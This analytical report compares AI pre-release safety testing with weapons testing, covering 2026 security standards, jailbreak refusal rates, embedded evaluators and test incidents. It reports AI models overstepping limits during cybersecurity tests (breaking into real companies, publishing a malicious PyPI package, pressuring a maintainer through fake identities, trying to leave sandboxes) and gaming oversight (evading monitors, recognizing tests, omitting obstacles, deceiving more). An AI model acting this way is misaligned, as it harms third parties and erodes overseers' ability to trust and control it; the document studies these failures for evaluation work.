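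RAND also defined five matching security levels. A company at level 3 can probably stop attackers up to tier 3 but should not expect to stop those in tier 4.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard falls near the third tier. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, it covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and states that use broad, untargeted methods. It explicitly excludes states that specifically target Anthropic and a handful of other groups with similar resources. It also excludes all sophisticated insiders, whereas until that month Anthropic had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. RAND puts insiders in the same tier as criminal syndicates, so the standard covers only part of that tier.

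Anthropic called the change minor. Eight days after it took effect, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Stating an exclusion is better than hiding it, and DOT&E also asks weapons programs to declare their limits. But Anthropic narrowed the gap between its standard and its defenses by covering fewer threats, which did not make it harder for a skilled employee to steal the weights.

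Google DeepMind has based its recommended security levels on RAND's. Its new standard is called Security Level 2+, which suggests it is stricter than level 2 but less strict than level 3. Under RAND's definitions, a company at level 2 can expect to stop a professional attacker working alone, but not a criminal syndicate.

The main misuse danger from ordinary accounts is a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets them past the safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic planned four layers of protection: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower and more thorough monitoring, and rapid repairs after someone finds a jailbreak. Companies can retest every jailbreak they know, but such tests show little about attacks nobody has invented yet.

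### Anthropic's Mythos and Fable

In 2026 Anthropic split its strongest models into two lines. It restricted Mythos to selected users, including companies in Project Glasswing, which use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. The aim is to give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get the same tools. On June 2 Anthropic widened access to Mythos to more users, including European organizations. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public with different safeguards. RUSI describes Fable 5 as a "Mythos-class" model.

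The wider release lasted three days. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The order cited national security and a jailbreak that adversaries might exploit. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because a partial suspension would have been too complicated. Anthropic and the government disagreed about the flaw, and after a meeting at the G7 summit they were reportedly working on a way to rate the severity of such flaws. Having that method beforehand would have helped, because almost any model can be jailbroken and what matters is how much harm the jailbreak allows.

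RUSI accepts that there are good reasons for tiered access but objects that companies choose the tiers case by case, without shared standards or a way for excluded users to appeal. It also warns that the suspension showed allied countries how quickly they could lose access to US models. But the episode also shows that AI developers can withdraw a system faster than weapons programs can. Anthropic withdrew its models almost at once, while the Navy needed years to take its anti-torpedo system off five carriers.

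In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), outside evaluators at METR later agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe from automated AI research. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In November Anthropic introduced another pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

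### GPT-5.6 and the government's preview

Later in June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns. *The Trump administration just quietly changed how OpenAI will launch its next model* (Tom's Guide, 2026), citing The Information, reported that OpenAI would start with a few partners, officials would approve customers one at a time, and a wider release would follow a few weeks later. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology had discussed the request with OpenAI.

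Approving customers limits who can use a model during a preview, but it does not test whether the safeguards would stop misuse by other people. That limit ends at general release. The preview therefore helps justify general release only if someone uses that time to attack the safeguards, or if defenders use it to fix their systems.

An executive order had already provided for such previews. According to RUSI, the White House published it on June 2, and it lets companies voluntarily show the government models above a certain capability before any other partner sees them. Tom's Guide reported instead that Trump had scrapped an order on voluntary reviews that month, but this may refer to a different draft. The capability threshold is classified, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the government is applying the same standard to every company.

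### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published much more evidence about Astra. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra's early test results were strong enough that the model might be Critical. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules, extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and promised to have government agencies and safety organizations test it.

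On September 1 OpenAI confirmed the rating in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In tests led by experts, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI nevertheless judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and released the model two days later. The main results it gave compare Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol:

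| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacks nearby systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56% of tests | Never |
| Serious misbehavior flagged in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | Baseline | About half as often |

The refusal rate is a large improvement, but 8.5 percent of the jailbreaks still worked on the model itself. If an attacker tried ten unrelated jailbreaks, each with an 8.5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or 59 percent. OpenAI has further layers of protection for this reason. If a classifier caught 95 percent of the jailbreaks that got past the model, the chance would drop to about 4 percent, provided that the two layers failed independently. A jailbreak designed to fool both layers would be more like a shared flaw that makes every interceptor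 in a salvo miss, and anyone could copy it.

The second test was a trap based on the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI ran it without the usual safeguards against hacking, so it measured what the model would do if those safeguards failed. That makes Astra's clean result more impressive, but the test simulated only one known type of incident.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, also reports a result that counts against the model. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, and it less often wrote down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. This weakens a safeguard that OpenAI was relying on for the release. OpenAI said that the problem appeared largely when testers told the model to evade monitoring, and that in other tests Astra broke fewer rules than GPT-5.6 Sol.

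Most of this evidence shows that Astra behaves better than the model before it. That does not make it good enough, just as improving on the older Vulcan did not make the Sergeant York gun good enough. The comparison is also harder to rely on when the new model can do more damage. OpenAI's leaders judged the remaining risk acceptable in absolute terms, under a framework they had called out of date two weeks earlier.

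Access widened in other ways after the release. On September 29, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card, the public record of its safety tests, to cover "dots", which are always-on agents that run on the model. Running continuously as an agent exposes the same model to more live systems and untrusted text than answering one question at a time.

### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had dropped the plan (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety work, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble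 staying within its authorized tasks.

This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company's own tests stopping a release. The standard seems to have been more than a formality, because OpenAI had already scheduled a newer model and had commercial reasons to ship it. But outsiders cannot tell how far short the model fell, and OpenAI itself set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision.

About seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to its coding agent, but people who use the model without that agent may not have this safeguard.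 In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

### How long outsiders get to test

Companies have often given outside testers only days with a new model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that an AI model compiled from public documents and a person spot-checked, covers releases up to April 2026. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025 and spent three weeks on it. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, had eight days with two versions of GPT-5.5. Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of that model because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

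The European Union's code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for testing most serious risks. The list includes only tests with a disclosed length, so it may not be typical. A few days are enough to repeat existing tests but hardly enough to design new ones, which matter most for new models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing outside evaluators into their offices in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR and compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

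The terms differ considerably:

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| DOT&E | Approves the plans for operational tests of major weapons | Must report to Congress; the public has lost access to its annual reports |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with tools and information similar to those of the company's own risk staff | Anthropic has no veto but can remove narrow categories of information |
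| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a few models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the group's access was not "employee-like". Transluce's staff can read the models' raw reasoning, but OpenAI had to approve the people Transluce sent. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and may publish which requests OpenAI refused. Its full report goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the company's managers will see what the public version leaves out.

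In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research likewise stressed its right to explain the limits of its work. But according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomed the program and the choice of evaluators, but thought the program fell short of Altman's promise.

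Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Employees can point to problems that an outsider would not think to look for. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too far to support a firm conclusion.

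Until at least October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what outside evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in a Reuters report, which is summarized in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators would expose trade secrets or take them to rivals. Anthropic said that groups it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new groups. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports.

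METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major result, gave its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, a broader right than the one it described in October. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern, and DOT&E also keeps its most sensitive findings classified. METR could list much of what was missing and explain whether it mattered, but readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

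The biggest difference from DOT&E is that the law bars a major weapon from full production until Congress has that office's opinion, whereas the AI evaluators work by agreement with the companies they assess. Transluce's published terms don't require OpenAI to wait for its findings before releasing a model. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's investors, can request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic can change the policy that grants these powers.

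The European Union's AI Office comes closer to DOT&E's legal position. Under the AI Act, it can demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and appoint independent experts to evaluate them. RUSI notes that companies are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator.

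## Where AI test results have not carried over to harder conditions

In the first seven months of 2026, Claude models broke into real organizations' computer systems during tests that Anthropic thought it had cut off from the internet. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, described three incidents, and the company found a fourth in August. Its usual pre-release tests had not shown that the models would behave this badly.

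### A simulation with a live internet connection

Anthropic began reviewing test runs after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had escaped a closed test and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs. It later scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious as the four incidents.

All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a made-up network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside security firm, had built the exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic's instructions also set no limits on where the models could search. Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking, as testers normally do when measuring what a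 model can do.

| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Accidentally cut off its own target, tried eight times to give up, then entered an outsider's machine and collected passwords | It used up its computing budget |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name and took user data | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it lost access |
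| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | PyPI removed the package within an hour |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It recognized that the target was real and stopped |

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because the models, in their written reasoning, had treated the internet as part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic changed that assessment and blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing the task. It also said it should not have relied on the models' written reasoning to make such strong claims about what they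 believed.

The new assessment relied partly on reruns. Researchers restarted a model partway through an incident, changed the evidence in front of it, and counted how often it continued. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had already recognized that the company was real, but assumed that the exercise covered it:

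| What the researchers added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| A banner saying that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The reruns also showed that one reassuring result was largely luck. In July, Anthropic had noted that the research model, the newest of the three it then knew about, was the only one to stop by itself, which fitted the idea that more advanced models behave better. When researchers restarted that model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again in only about 5.5 percent of reruns.

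Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. The models did not hide their actions or pursue goals beyond the exercise, and the classifiers on the public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. A monitor that reviews records afterwards did worse, flagging only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the monitor, itself an AI model, accepted Mythos 5's statements that it was in a simulation. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when the written reasoning was removed.

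### Internet access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident, but it had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, a model took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

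These figures imply that nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. But the runs were not independent samples, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible by permitted means, but in others models went out of bounds even though they had what they needed.

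AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admitted that it had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It paused its riskiest tests. By October 1 it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer.

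### Three simulations with different answers

Before these incidents, Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since simulated three such situations, using another AI model to simulate the environment. In one, a model could solve a capture-the-flag task only by going outside its stated limits. In another, a model could finish a coding task only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it runs in. The third copied parts of the attack on Hugging Face.

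| Model | Severely harmful act in the capture-the-flag task | Tried to leave the sandbox | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

A company that had tested Mythos 5.1 only in the sandbox would have seen no problem. Mythos 5 never attacked the simulated Hugging Face, although it had attacked a real company in an earlier exercise. The simulation did not measure whatever had gone wrong with Mythos 5, but it could detect a model willing to attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its grading attacked in 38 percent of runs.

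Anthropic cautions against reading these percentages as rates in ordinary use. The model that simulates the test environment tries to provoke bad behavior, and nobody knows how often users give a model an impossible task with unclear limits.

In OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-6 Astra never attacked nearby systems. But on September 28, more than three weeks after Astra's release began, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks plant malicious code in software that others install. Both results can be right because the two tests measured different behavior.

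### Networks with nobody defending them

Other tests measure how well a model can attack when testers ask it to. The simplest ones use isolated tasks, but a real attack links many steps. If a model had a 96 percent chance of completing each of 32 steps and could not retry, it would complete all of them only 27 percent of the time. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) reports that *CAIBench*, a collection of cybersecurity tests, showed that scores on isolated tasks do not reliably predict success in a complete attack.

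AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The first, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this model was the first to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The same model succeeded at 73 percent of isolated expert-level tasks.

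The Last Ones had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and it did not penalize models for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but that it "cannot say for sure" about well-defended ones. This was a fair reading of the evidence. A lack of evidence about hard targets is a reason not to rely on a weapon, and when the test is for dangerous abilities, it is also a reason not to assume that those targets are safe.

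AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports results from a harder range, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models took control of the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it had nearly completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder.

| Range | Defenses | Result |
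|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | No active defenders; no penalty for alerts | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 with a newer version. GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control network | Same | Newer version of Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened, with automatic protection on the machines, but nobody responding to alerts | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra: every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

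Zero Energy still differs from a well-defended company in important ways. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. The network was small, had no real users and lacked the cloud services that most organizations use. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI intended. The network also had no security team, human or AI, to respond.

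That last gap matters because the attacks were slow. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The range cannot show whether a security team would notice an intruder in that time and shut it out, or miss the alerts.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommended that testers include active defenders, and researchers have started to do so. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI attacks the same kind of network with and without AI defenders that can change the network during the attack. The difference between the two results measures the defenders' effect, which AISI's published scores cannot measure.

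Even the order of difficulty can be hard to predict. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63 percent of the challenges labeled easy, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. The labels reflect the designers' expectations, and some medium challenges were evidently harder for the model than some hard ones. Speed is a more reliable guide to a missile's threat class than these labels are to the difficulty of a hacking task.

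A low score may also reflect a weak test. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that models improved as testers gave them more computing power, with no sign of a plateau. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that outside evaluators would miss fewer dangerous abilities with more time and access.

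### When a model recognizes the test

Some models reason about whether they are in a test and how the testers will grade them. OpenAI calls this "metagaming" and measures it from the model's written reasoning. OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming" when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was supposed to show.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, as quoted in Mowshowitz's November commentary. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A count of such signs in written reasoning misses any awareness that the model does not write down, so even a low count would not be very reassuring.

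Suppose a model recognizes 80 percent of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves 5 percent of the time when it thinks the situation is real. Testers will see misbehavior in 1 percent of runs. If the model suspects a test only 10 percent of the time in ordinary use, it will misbehave in 4.5 percent of real cases. Running the same test more times would make the 1 percent estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 4.5 percent.

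Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag task, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so their rates of 31 and 33 percent may overstate the danger in real use. But Mythos 5 had wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet. Anthropic suggests that models may be too quick to conclude this because so much of their training takes place in simulations. The rate of harm in real use would then depend on how often a model mistakes reality for a test, which a simulation cannot measure directly.

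There was also some evidence that Mythos 5's answers depended on who might see them. When researchers asked about its actions, it was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answer.

### How this differs from testing a weapon

Weapons testers worry that the target is too slow or the crew too well prepared, but the target drone and the interceptor don't behave differently because they are in a test. An AI model may, if it can detect the test. AI testers therefore have to make the test realistic enough for the model as well as for the people who read the results.

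AI tests are far easier to repeat than missile tests. The homeland missile defense system has made ten intercept attempts since 2006, while Anthropic ran its simulated capture-the-flag task 150 times. Researchers can also restart a model just before a bad decision and change one piece of evidence, as they did with Opus 4.7, but they can't do this with an interceptor. However, repetition is easy only in a simulation. When AISI made its tests more realistic by allowing internet access, it put strangers at risk, much as the Navy would endanger a crew by flying a supersonic target straight at a ship.

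A model's uses are also much more varied than the conditions a missile defense faces. Those conditions are a limited number of combinations of speed, decoys and raid size, and testers can at least list most of them. Users give a general-purpose model coding tasks, medical questions and access to their email, sometimes with contradictory instructions. Attackers add to the variety, and safeguards that hold against known attacks, such as those in OpenAI's own test set, can fail when attackers adapt.

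A model may also change between the test and the release. AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview after its first report, and successes on The Last Ones rose from three in ten attempts to six in ten. That difference alone could be chance, since two equally good versions would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. But the new version also completed Cooling Tower, which the old one could not. AISI warned in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that later versions of the same model can significantly change estimates of its abilities.

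Retesting helps only if the test can detect the change. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with tasks that rewarded it for accepting that something was impossible or off limits, and another without them. It left the tasks out of the second version partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much easier to use, and Anthropic chose it for release. The company now thinks that leaving the tasks out was a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behavior.

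The Pentagon's January 2023 directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* addressed some of these problems by requiring realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures, and new tests when a system's operating state changed, for example through machine learning. Under a similar rule, an AI company could not rely on an old version's results for a new one. But the Pentagon wrote the directive for weapons, whose missions officials can define in advance, so it gives much less help in choosing which of a general-purpose model's many uses to test.

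### Results that did carry over

Tests of hacking ability have predicted some real-world performance. AISI concluded in its April report that a model could attack weakly defended systems. In Anthropic's incidents, models broke into real organizations, mostly by exploiting weak passwords and other basic flaws, and two of the organizations noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. These models were different from the one in AISI's report, but the type of target was similar.

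Models have also found real faults for defenders. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which teams from nine public bodies used models to search published government code. The teams reported 407 findings, some of them critical, for £13,000 in computing charges, or about £32 each. Their experience supported AISI's earlier research, which had suggested that many leading models perform about equally well at this work if people organize it properly. People still had to check the results, and some of the faults were already known. Because the models could read the code, the exercise is weak evidence of how well they would break into a guarded network.

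A trial on AISI's own systems came closer to that. AISI had several models look for weaknesses in a staging system, a working copy used for trials, with the same defenses as the live one. Every model found something worth fixing, using skills similar to those tested on the cyber ranges.

These results don't show how often criminals will use such abilities. Martin reported that by late September software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. A test can measure whether a model is able to break into a network, but the number of attacks also depends on who has access to the model and what they want.
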